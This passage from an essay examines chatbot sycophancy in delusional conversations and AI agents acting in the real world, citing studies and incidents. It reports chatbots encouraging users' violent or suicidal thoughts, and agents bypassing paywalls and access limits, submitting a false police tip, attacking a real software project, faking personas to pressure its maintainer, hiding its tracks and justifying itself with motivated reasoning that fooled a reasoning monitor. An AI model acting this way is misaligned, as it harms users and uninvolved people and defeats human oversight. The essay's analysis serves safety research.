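Brooks then wrote to OpenAI's support team. After some automated messages, the team explained how to change the name ChatGPT used for him. When he protested that he was reporting psychological harm, he received a general message about chatbots making mistakes. Adler also found that OpenAI's safety tools repeatedly flag ChatGPT's messages to Brooks. This suggests that the company had tools that could have detected the problem, though it doesn't show that anybody at OpenAI saw a warning in May.

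Adler recommends giving chatbots an up-to-date list of their own features and regularly testing whether they describe themselves honestly. This would have spared Brooks several hours of waiting for a review that didn't exist, though it wouldn't have stopped the story about the formula.

### The chat logs of 19 harmed users

Brooks's case is unusually well documented, but it is only one case. Moore, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, collected logs from 19 people whose use of chatbots had harmed them psychologically. They recruited participants through a survey and a support group, and some had already appeared in news stories. The logs contain 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations.

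The researchers read samples of the logs and drew up 28 codes for what users and chatbots did. One code marks a chatbot claiming to have feelings, and another marks a user expressing suicidal thoughts. They had a language model, Gemini 3 Flash, score every message from 0 to 10 on each code, with the three preceding messages as context. On a sample of 560 messages, Gemini agreed with the majority of human coders 78% of the time. Two researchers also checked every message that Gemini had marked as suicidal or violent, and rejected 51 of the 133 marked as violent.

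More than 70% of the chatbots' messages were sycophantic, though the most common sign of sycophancy was summarising what the user had just said, which good listeners also do. More worryingly, 37.5% of the chatbots' messages attributed great significance to the user or the user's ideas.

Users expressed thoughts of suicide or self-harm in 69 of the checked messages and violent thoughts in 82. The table shows how often chatbots responded in each way.

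| Chatbot's response | After suicidal thoughts | After violent thoughts |
|---|---|---|
| Acknowledged the feelings | 66.2% | 59.6% |
| Discouraged the act | 56.4% | 16.7% |
| Encouraged or facilitated it | 9.9% | 33.3% |

In one conversation, a user believed that an AI company had killed his AI girlfriend and said he would find a way to kill the people responsible. The chatbot suggested that he first try to bring her back and then, if he still wanted to burn them, do it with her beside him. In improv terms, the reply is a "yes, and" because it accepts the girlfriend, her death and the revenge, and adds the idea of bringing her back.

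Another participant started using a chatbot to write fiction and came to believe that the chatbot was a sentient version of one of the characters. At some point the participant evidently stopped treating the story as pretence, but the chatbot continued it.

When either side sent a romantic message, the rest of the conversation tended to be more than twice as long. Romance could keep people talking, but people who are already attached to a chatbot would also be more romantic and talk to it for longer. Moore and colleagues acknowledge that their results are correlations.

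The study included only people who had been harmed, so it can't show how common such harm is. It also had no comparison group of heavy users who weren't harmed. Chatbots might have flattered those users just as often, in which case flattery alone wouldn't explain the harm. The researchers also left out logs that showed no sign of delusion. Most of the messages came from GPT-4o, so the percentages are a poor guide to newer models.

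### How small chances add up

It can be hard to see how a chatbot that sometimes challenges false claims could let so many through. Here is an illustration with invented numbers. Suppose a user introduces 20 false premises, one per turn, and the chatbot has a 10% chance of challenging each one. The chance that it lets all of them pass is

0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.12

So the story would get through unchallenged about 12% of the time. Now suppose that accepted premises make later ones harder to challenge, so that the chance halves after every five turns, from 10% to 5%, 2.5% and finally 1.25%. The chance that all 20 pass becomes

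0.9⁵ × 0.95⁵ × 0.975⁵ × 0.9875⁵ ≈ 0.38

The whole story now passes 38% of the time, more than three times as often as with a steady 10% chance of a challenge per turn. The difference is largest in the late turns, when the most extreme claims usually come. A story that reaches turn 15 has only a 6% chance of being challenged in the last five turns when the chance falls, compared with 41% when it stays at 10%.

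In real conversations, however, a chatbot might become more likely to object as claims get wilder, because wilder claims are easier to recognise as false. Experiments could test whether this happens.

### Tests of newer models

Several studies from 2026 suggest that long conversations make models more likely to give in. *SPINE* (2026) had a simulated user challenge each model for up to 25 turns, adapting each challenge to the previous reply. Every model tested gave in more often as the conversation got longer.

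Moore, Mock and colleagues (2026), in *DelusionEval*, replayed parts of the harmed users' real conversations to newer models. They gave each model the conversation up to one of the user's messages and scored its reply. The next test used the original transcript again, so a good reply never changed the rest of the conversation. The table shows the share of replies with each kind of behaviour.

| Replies | Sycophantic | Delusional | Romantic, friendly or similar | Helped with harm |
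|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original chatbots | 62% | 86% | 67% | 12% |
| GPT-4o, replayed | 36% | 50% | 36% | 7% |
| GPT-5.4, replayed | about 21% | 16% | 11% | under 1% |

GPT-5.4 did far better than the original chatbots, but part of the difference arose because the researchers picked passages where the chatbot had behaved badly. For the same reason, even GPT-4o, which had written most of the original replies, looked much better on a second try. Comparing the bottom two rows is fairer and still shows a large improvement. Newer models weren't better in every way, though. Claude Opus 4.7 expressed affection or a bond with the user about twice as often as the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5.

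The researchers then put more of the earlier conversation in front of the same passages. With 350 extra messages, the rate of failing to discourage self-harm rose from 30.0% to 41.1%. Long histories contain more bad replies for a model to imitate, but even after allowing for this, each extra 100 messages raised the rate of delusional replies by about four percentage points. The effect on sycophancy was too small to distinguish from zero.

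The models were continuing stories that other chatbots had helped to write, and their own replies might never have taken the stories that far. But some models that write private reasoning used the story as an excuse for their replies. Qwen3.5-397B often reasoned that the conversation was role-play or creative writing. In one case it reasoned that it shouldn't claim to be sentient in a scientific sense, but that it was alive "within the narrative" through the user's love.

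In *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions*, Sterna, Dudzic and colleagues (2026) sent each of 15 models the same 30 messages, one a day, over a whole conversation. The messages came from an invented user who was isolated and short of sleep, and who slowly became psychotic. Four trained psychology students rated every reply. The table gives results for ten of the models.

| Model | First day it treated the user as possibly ill | First day it advised using chatbots less or stopping |
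|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3 | 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 | 7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 6 | 7 |
| GPT-5.1 Instant | 7 | Never |
| GPT-5.1 Thinking | 14 | Never |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 21 | 21 |
| GPT-4o | 22 | 28 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 26 | 29 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Never | Never |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Never | Never |

Claude Opus 4.1 went along with the user for three weeks, then changed its approach almost overnight and ended the conversation on day 30. So models can become more likely to object when the claims get extreme, contrary to the second half of the illustration, but three weeks is a long time for somebody who is becoming ill. The GPT-5.1 models, by contrast, recognised what was happening and comforted the user, but they offered themselves as the helper and never suggested that the user take a break from talking to them.

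Objecting early isn't always right either. Sterna and colleagues call Claude Haiku 4.5's response premature, and a user who was only tired and stressed might have found it insulting. Each model had only one conversation, and the user's messages stayed the same whatever the model replied, so the study can't show whether an earlier warning would have helped.

Aquilina, Nihalani and colleagues (2026) studied the effects of accepted premises more directly in *Lost in Delusion*. They simulated 4,200 conversations of 16 turns, in which users became distressed and finally talked about harming themselves or others. Each conversation had two versions, one with a delusion and one without. In the versions with a delusion, GPT-5.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 confirmed the false belief in fewer than 5% of replies, Llama 3.3 70B in 41%, and three smaller models in 53% to 61%.

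In the most dangerous turns, OLMo 3 7B, one of the smaller models, directed users to help in 37% of its replies when the conversation involved no delusion, but in only 8% when it did. Yet when the researchers asked it to rate the user's distress, it recognised it about equally well in both versions of the conversation.

Runs of accepted premises correlated with fewer safety interventions in the delusional conversations (−0.44) but with slightly more in the others (0.26). Comforting the user showed no such difference between the two groups. Aquilina and colleagues suggest that each unchallenged delusional premise adds to a "narrative debt" that makes it harder to intervene later, much as happens to the court clerk. The correlation can't prove this explanation, because a model that is bad at spotting delusions would also accept more premises and intervene less.

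Audits of the consumer apps also find improvement. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, 2026) found that ChatGPT-5 reinforced delusions less than GPT-4o but still rarely pushed back. 404 Media's *Researchers Simulated a Delusional User to Test Chatbot Safety* describes a simulation in which the newer ChatGPT model and Claude slowed the user down, while Grok and Gemini encouraged the delusions. The best models now resist simulated delusions well in 16-turn conversations, but Brooks's conversation had more than 5,000 exchanges.

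### Bringing in a fresh view

Brooks asked for his reality checks inside the conversation that had misled him. Shnaidman (2026), in *Reset Is Not Recovery*, tested whether this kind of check can work. Seven small open models answered multiple-choice questions, such as whether toads are frogs (they are). A simulated user kept insisting on a particular wrong answer and then took it back. Shnaidman measured what remained of the pressure as

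Δ = p(after) − p(clean)

where p(after) is the probability that the model gave to the wrong answer afterwards, and p(clean) is the probability it gave when nobody had pushed it. If the model recovered completely, Δ would be about zero. When the user told the smallest model to ignore the earlier claims, Δ was still 0.63 on the harder of two sets of questions.

With seven models and two sets of questions, there were 14 combinations to test.

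| What happened after the pressure | Combinations that recovered |
|---|---|
| The user withdrew the claim, or the model got a stronger instruction or checked its own answer | 2 or 3 of 14 |
| A neutral summary replaced the conversation | 11 of 14 |
| The software rebuilt the facts of the task | 12 of 14 |
| The software deleted the pressure | 14 of 14 |

The perfect score for deletion is unsurprising, because deletion leaves the model with almost the same question as in the clean test. The first group's failure is more informative. Saying "ignore that" leaves the false claim in the text the model uses to produce its next reply.

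Even with the old conversation kept, accuracy rose from 37% to 93% when Shnaidman added trusted outside evidence. The evidence came from the test's own answers, so this is a best case, but the result fits what happened when Brooks took Gemini's verdict back to ChatGPT.

A company could use these results to build a fresh-context review. After a set number of turns, the software would send the main claims to a second copy of the model that hadn't seen the conversation. In Brooks's case, the message might say that a man with no training in mathematics believes he has broken standard encryption and that no expert has confirmed it. The second copy would probably answer as Gemini did.

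If that message summarises the conversation, it can repeat the story as fact. Shnaidman's neutral summaries included a statement that no user claim counted as verified evidence. Aquilina and colleagues had models write an ordinary summary before each reply, and this reduced the number of safety interventions. A reviewer also needs enough context to recognise a novel or a game, and without it might warn a thriller writer that her secret agents aren't real.

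The reviewer could instead read the whole conversation without taking part, like a castmate watching from the side. *Response and Prompt Evaluation to Prevent Parasocial Relationships with Chatbots* (2025) proposes a second model that checks every message this way for signs of unhealthy attachment. This reviewer has more context, but it is also exposed to the same story. It may be less likely to be swayed because its task is to judge the story rather than continue it, though nobody seems to have compared the two kinds of reviewer on conversations as long as Brooks's.

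Reminding the original chatbot what to look for can also help, if the reminder is specific. Aquilina and colleagues found that asking the weaker models to assess the user's distress reduced harmful replies in ordinary conversations but not in delusional ones. Asking them to look for delusions and then plan a response reduced confirmation of the delusion. But Llama 3.1 8B flagged delusions in 62% of the messages that had none, and OLMo missed 80% of the real ones. *AI Psychosis* (2026) reports that escalation weakened considerably when a chatbot's replies took account of a running score of the user's delusional language.

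Users can do a simple version of the review themselves by opening a new chat and describing the claim as if somebody else had made it. They should turn off the chatbot's memory first. ChatGPT's memory is on by default and can bring details from old conversations into a new one.

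## When an agent's words have real effects

When Allan Brooks believed he had cracked the encryption that protects global payments, he had to write to the security agencies himself to warn them, which gave him time to reconsider. An agent, meaning an AI model that can act through tools such as email, could have sent those warnings within seconds of accepting his premise.

### What changes when a reply is also an action

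An improviser can say "I've told your mother you're pregnant" to give her partner something to play with. If an AI agent messages someone's mother to say her daughter is pregnant, the mother receives the news, and she never agreed to take part in a pretence. Improvisers can rescue almost any line by finding a reason for it afterwards, but the agent can't make the mother forget the news by sending another message.

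Adding to an offer also becomes riskier. Suppose a user writes, "I'm seeing my sister in Leeds on Friday, so find me a train." If a chatbot mentions a good restaurant near the station, the user can ignore the suggestion. If an agent books a table there and pays the deposit, it has spent the user's money on a dinner the user didn't request. Both responses build on what the user said, but the booking needed permission. An agent can still be a generous partner by suggesting additions before acting on them, for example by saying a table is free at seven and asking whether to book it.

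Improvisers can use anything in the room as an offer, including a noise from the audience. An agent that treated everything it read as an offer would be easy to hijack. When an agent opens a web page, the software adds the page to the same text that contains the user's instructions. If the page has a sentence telling AI assistants to forward their users' email, that sentence ends up beside the real request. Security researchers call such a planted instruction a prompt injection. OpenAI's Model Spec gives text from web pages and files no authority by default, and Anthropic's constitution tells Claude to treat instructions inside a document as information about the document. The agent can still use the page as evidence. If a museum's website lists it as closed on Mondays, the agent should plan the visit for another day.

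An agent should also treat obstacles differently from how an improviser would. When his partner says the river is dry, the farmer can announce that he'll use the well, and the scene is better for it. When an agent meets a password or a fee, someone has usually decided to restrict access, and probably wanted to prevent workarounds. An agent should work around faults, such as a broken link or a program that crashes, because it would be useless if it gave up at each one. But if it meets a restriction it has no permission to bypass, it should stop and tell the user.

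### Theatre that involves the public

Some theatre also has real effects on people who have agreed to very little. *Sleep No More*, an immersive version of *Macbeth* by the British company Punchdrunk, ran in New York from 2011 to 2025 and let masked visitors follow the performers from room to room. Everyone there had bought a ticket or was being paid, and they all knew it was a show, but knowing this didn't settle what visitors could do to the performers. BuzzFeed News reported in 2018 that performers and staff accused visitors of groping them.

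In invisible theatre, which the Brazilian director Augusto Boal developed in the 1970s, actors rehearse a scene and then play it in a public place without telling anyone that it is a performance. *Theatre of the Oppressed* describes a scene in a hotel restaurant, where a customer eats an expensive meal, says he can't pay, and offers to work off the bill. He asks how much the hotel pays the person who takes out the rubbish. Other actors, posing as diners, keep the argument about wages going. Boal insisted that the actors never reveal themselves, because the scene would lose its effect if they did.

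The actors gave the waiter a real crisis at work without asking him, and he couldn't have used a stop signal because he didn't know there was a scene to stop. In Goffman's terms, they were keying among themselves and fabricating for everybody else. A defender of Boal can say that the low wages were real, and that people who knew it was a play would have watched instead of taking part, but neither point means the waiter consented.

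An agent that contacts strangers under a false name puts them in the waiter's position. The agent has no political argument to justify this, and it may be that no human knows it is happening. A user can accept risks for themselves, but not for the person who receives the email.

### The false tip in Philadelphia

On 18 July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, filled in a form on a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders, indicating that it might have information about a case. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), Anthropic had assigned the model to invent example tasks for randomly selected web pages and carry them out. The tip was marked as spam in the site's records, and nobody forwarded it to the police. Anthropic told the police about it on 7 October, almost 12 weeks later, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia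 police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"*.

A form for collecting information is meant to be answered, and the model answered this one. The task was only an exercise, but the form belonged to real detectives and the case involved a real victim. The model could probably have completed the exercise by filling in the form without sending it.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) groups the behaviour it found into four categories:

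- Claude used a basic software flaw to run commands on a server.
- It submitted sensitive forms on real websites when it shouldn't have.
- It got around restrictions to reach data that required a fee or an access token.
- It evaded limits on the tool it used to fetch web pages.

Anthropic calls most of this "persistence", which it defines as Claude working around a restriction instead of stopping when it can't complete a task as given. The same habit would be a virtue in an improviser. The company judged the real-world impact minimal and said, according to Fortune, that it was changing its training to make such behaviour less likely.

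These failures didn't come from people asking Claude to attack anything. *Anthropic이 공개한, Claude 모델 평가 중 발생한 4가지 의도치 않은 행동들* (2026), a summary on a Korean programming forum, says the cases described in detail arose during work such as web searches, scientific analysis and form-filling. It also says Anthropic thinks clearer instructions might have prevented some of them, although people give agents unclear tasks every day.

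### The attack on a real software project

A more serious incident happened the same month at UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute. The institute was testing how well models could break into a simulated computer network and find a protected piece of data. It had given the agents internet access so they could download tools, and had switched off the models' cybersecurity safeguards.

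UK AISI's *Incident Report* counts 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) confirms that Mythos 5 went beyond the exercise in 9 of its 43 runs.

In the worst run, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real open-source project, then created several fake people to press the project's maintainer to approve it. Boal's planted diners also posed as people they weren't, but they did it to start an argument about wages, not to get a stranger to accept harmful code. When somebody publicly challenged the submission, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The maintainer refused the code, and the institute found no evidence of real-world harm.

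The agents also accepted offers from one another. One agent left public messages inviting others to collaborate, with instructions for reusing accounts it had set up. Agents in later runs found and used those accounts.

UK AISI's first explanation is that the agent persisted in looking for ways to reach its goal, and some of the ways it found involved trying to deceive people. The task was also hard, and in some runs a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe that no solution existed within the rules. Difficulty doesn't fully explain the misbehaviour, because it also occurred in runs where the agent had what it needed to solve the task properly. Nobody had told the agents to leave outsiders alone, and the institute says it hadn't been clear that models with alignment training needed to be told.

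### Telling the model that its target was real

During the incident, Mythos 5 described the people it was targeting as "personas" in the exercise. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) examines whether this belief explains the attack. If it does, correcting the belief should have stopped the model, just as an actor would put down the gun in her hand if she learned it was loaded.

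Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues tested this in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026) by replaying the incident offline. On long tasks, the software periodically replaces the history with a summary so that the model doesn't run out of room. The researchers took the summary from just before the model submitted the malicious code and removed misleading words such as "persona". They then added up to 16 statements indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the exercise and that the model was on the real internet. Another model simulated the results of the first model's actions for up to 50 turns. The researchers ran 25 continuations for each number of statements they tried, and counted the attack as continuing if the model carried out, attempted or prepared for a harmful action against the maintainer.

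With all 16 statements in place, Mythos 5 continued in every run. The researchers also asked it directly about the situation. After about four statements, it usually answered that an attack would harm a real person and was outside the exercise, yet it attacked just as often as before.

Järviniemi and colleagues then added a section to the summary telling the model not to attack. The model still continued the attack in 3 of 25 runs, which is alarming, but it stopped in the other 22. The explicit prohibition usually changed the model's actions, while the facts had changed what it said about the attack. They point out that such rules would normally appear in the user's or company's instructions, which might influence the model more than a line in a summary.

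The gap between answers and actions wasn't unique to Mythos 5. Six of the seven models in the main comparison often attacked in circumstances where, when asked, they said attacking would harm real people. The seventh, Claude Opus 5.5, never attacked. The result depends partly on the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, they found a clear gap in just three models.

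One possible explanation is that alignment training works better for answering questions than for long, difficult tasks. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest this but couldn't examine how the companies had trained the models. If they are right, a developer can't check an agent's conduct by asking it what it thinks of a plan.

### Justifying the evidence

The models often gave bad reasons for calling the maintainer simulated. Järviniemi and colleagues compiled 15 kinds of invalid argument, and Mythos 5 used them more than any other model they compared. It treated signs that the maintainer used AI programming tools as proof that he was a planted character, although plenty of human programmers use them. It sometimes cited the date, 2026, as a sign that the environment was fake, when it really was 2026. It also made the circular argument that the exercise must have a solution, so the person blocking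 it must be part of the exercise.

Improvisers would recognise this as justification. In the scene that Fratelli Bologna's trainer remembered, something crashed to the floor and the actor made it part of the haunted house. Mythos 5 similarly treated each piece of evidence of the real world as another detail of the simulation. But the actor and his audience knew where the noise had come from, and the pretence didn't put anyone outside the room at risk.

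All the invalid arguments the researchers found supported carrying on, so they call the behaviour "motivated reasoning". They say it was probably directed at finishing the task, but that their evidence about its cause is indirect. Only 11% to 57% of the attacking runs, depending on the model, contained any explicit reasoning about harm to real people or systems.

Anthropic found a similar pattern in four earlier incidents involving its own tests. It had told the models that they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake left them connected. In one incident, Mythos 5 published a malicious package in a public software library, and 15 real systems installed it. Anthropic first said that the models seemed to have attacked real targets because they thought the targets were simulated. In its later *Alignment Assessment of Recent Cybersecurity Incidents*, Anthropic withdrew this explanation,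 saying it shouldn't have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on what Claude said it believed.

In the later assessment, researchers showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 individual results from the incident without the preceding history, and these copies were much more likely to conclude that the system was real. This resembles what happened when Brooks took his formula to Gemini, and it suggests that the model could read the evidence correctly when it had no task to finish. Studies of the model's internal activity found only weak evidence that its statements differed from its internal representations, so it remains unclear whether it fooled itself, misreported its beliefs or had no settled belief.

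Other Claude models went wrong at different points. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that it was allowed to attack because the company had the same name as the fictional target. When Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model attacked much less often. An internal research model first decided that it was on a copy of the entire internet, then realised its mistake and stopped. Stopping may have been luck, since the model kept attacking in most of the reruns.

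The bad reasoning could also mislead a reviewer. Anthropic tested a monitor that reads a model's reasoning after the event and found that it would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the model's account led it to conclude that everything was simulated. A separate system that blocks dangerous actions as they happen reliably caught such behaviour. Outside review therefore needs to check an agent's actions as well as its account of them.

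### Would other models do the same?

Järviniemi and colleagues also gave eight models 100 different simulated exercises, each beginning with a summary of failed attempts. They recorded whether the model tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the exercise and, when models held back, the main reason they gave.

| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason for holding back |
|---|---|---|
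| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical barriers |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Outside the task or harmful |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical barriers |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Outside the task or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Outside the task or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Outside the task or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Outside the task or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical barriers |

The last column matters as much as the percentages. GPT-5.5 never tried to deliver the code, mostly because it ran into practical difficulties. A more capable model with the same tendencies might have succeeded. Opus 4.8's figure may also be too low, because it often ran out of room before the exercise ended.

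The newer Claude models did much better than Mythos 5, but they also suspected more often that somebody was testing their alignment. Mythos 5 mentioned this possibility in only 2% of runs. A model that behaves well because it thinks it is being tested may behave differently in real use, and the researchers couldn't separate this effect from a real improvement. The results were less reassuring in Anthropic's own recreation of the earlier incident, where Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs, and Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 in about 30%. Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so only after saying, correctly, that the environment was simulated.

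This makes the tests hard to interpret. GPT-6 Astra stated in 89% of runs that the results of its actions were fabricated. It was right, so it might not attack a real network in the same way, but the attacks were still outside its task. However, Mythos 5 said similar things about real people, and Järviniemi and colleagues cite an OpenAI figure of 0.76% for how often simulation came up in the reasoning of models doing the company's internal work. They recommend treating bad behaviour in a test as important evidence even when the model says it knows it is being tested.

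All these exercises concerned cybersecurity, where the assignment is often to attack something, so they can't show how often an agent arranging somebody's holiday would mistreat a stranger. But the Philadelphia tip shows that even outside a hacking exercise, an agent can act on a real person's website as if nothing there mattered.

### A threshold for accepting doubtful premises

A simple calculation shows why an agent should be stricter than an improviser about what it accepts. This is an illustration with invented numbers, not a formula that developers use. Let p be the probability that a premise is true, B the benefit of acting on it if it is true, and H the harm of acting on it if it is false. Acting has an expected value of

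pB − (1 − p)H

If doing nothing is worth zero, acting is worthwhile only when this is positive, which means

p > H / (B + H)

On stage, accepting a false premise does almost no harm. If accepting a true premise has a benefit of B = 1 and accepting a false one has a harm of H = 0.1, accepting is worthwhile when the premise is more than 0.1/1.1, or about 9%, likely to be true, so an improviser can accept nearly anything. For an irreversible action with B = 1 and H = 50, the threshold is 50/51, or about 98%.

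Suppose the secretary of a choir tells an agent, "Everyone's saved the concert recordings, so delete the folder." The folder holds the original recordings, and there is no backup. The agent can see that every member has opened the folder, but not whether they saved anything, so it estimates a 90% probability that they all did. That would be more than enough on stage, but it is below the 98% needed to justify deleting the folder. If deletion is worth 1 when everyone has saved the recordings and −50 when someone hasn't, its expected value is 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 50 = −4.1.

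The agent could instead ask the secretary to check, which would take a minute of her time, a loss of, say, 0.1. If her answer is always right, the agent deletes the folder only when that is safe, so asking is worth 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. The agent could also move the folder to a bin that empties after 30 days and tell her. If there is a 4% chance that nobody notices a missing copy in time, the expected harm falls to 0.04 × 50 = 2.

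| What the agent does | Expected value |
|---|---|
| Deletes the folder | −4.1 |
| Does nothing | 0 |
| Moves it to the bin for 30 days | 0.7 |
| Asks first | 0.8 |

Asking is slightly better than using the bin, but if the secretary is on a long flight, the bin is a good substitute. With these numbers, asking is better than immediate deletion unless the agent is more than 99.8% sure, because a question is such a small burden compared with losing the recordings. Asking is better than doing nothing if the premise is more than 10% likely.

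This assumes that the secretary checks before answering. If she would wrongly say yes in a fifth of the cases where somebody has no copy, the value of asking falls by 0.1 × 0.2 × 50 = 1, to −0.2, and the agent would do better to leave the folder alone.

The calculation has two larger weaknesses. It adds up everyone's gains and losses, so a big enough benefit to the user could justify harming a stranger who never agreed to the risk. It also relies on the agent's own estimate of p. If Mythos 5 had put the chance that the maintainer was simulated at 99%, the attack would have passed the test. So some actions, such as deceiving outsiders or entering other people's systems, need clear authorisation however confident the agent is. The threshold is more useful for ordinary decisions within the user's own affairs, such as those about the choir's folder.

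### Do agents ask first?

In principle, an agent can stop and ask what its partner meant, which an improviser can't do without spoiling the scene. Most of the public evidence on how often agents stop to ask comes from companies measuring their own products.

OpenAI trained Operator, an early web-browsing agent, to ask for confirmation before actions such as buying something or sending an email. According to its January 2025 system card, Operator asked in 92% of the cases where it should have, across 607 tasks covering 20 kinds of risky action. It therefore missed about one in twelve, and these misses matter more than lapses in politeness because they can result in an email to the wrong person. OpenAI has since replaced Operator, so the figure is useful only as a baseline for comparison with current agents.

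Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined real use of Claude Code, the company's programming agent, and found that on the most complex tasks, Claude stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often as people interrupted it. This is encouraging, but an agent that often asks what the user wants may still not ask before doing something irreversible. The same study estimated that only 0.8% of the actions agents took through Anthropic's developer interface were irreversible. If so, an agent that could recognise these actions could ask before each one without becoming tiresome.

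People don't always think carefully about an agent's permission requests. Anthropic reported in 2026 that users approved 93% of Claude Code's requests. Most of those actions may well have been fine, but somebody who has clicked "yes" forty times in an afternoon is likely to click it again, as the reader of the HowlRound essay did in the circle game. Anthropic introduced an automatic mode in which a separate program judges each action and blocks dangerous ones, so that people don't have to approve them all. In Anthropic's tests, this program would have stopped two of the three main incidents in the company's September assessment.

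We can learn little about asking from the UK AISI and Anthropic incidents, because the agents were working for hours without a person in the conversation. At least one agent seems to have needed a way to stop. Anthropic reports that an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into other people's systems after it had been unable to abort its task. An agent that works alone needs a way to stop that doesn't count as failing, and someone who will read its message when it stops.

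When an agent can ask a person, the wording of the question matters. If it asks the choir's secretary, "Delete the folder?", she may just repeat what she has already said. She is more likely to notice the problem if the agent tells her, "I can see that everyone opened the recordings, but not that they saved them, and this is the only copy. Could you check before I delete it?"
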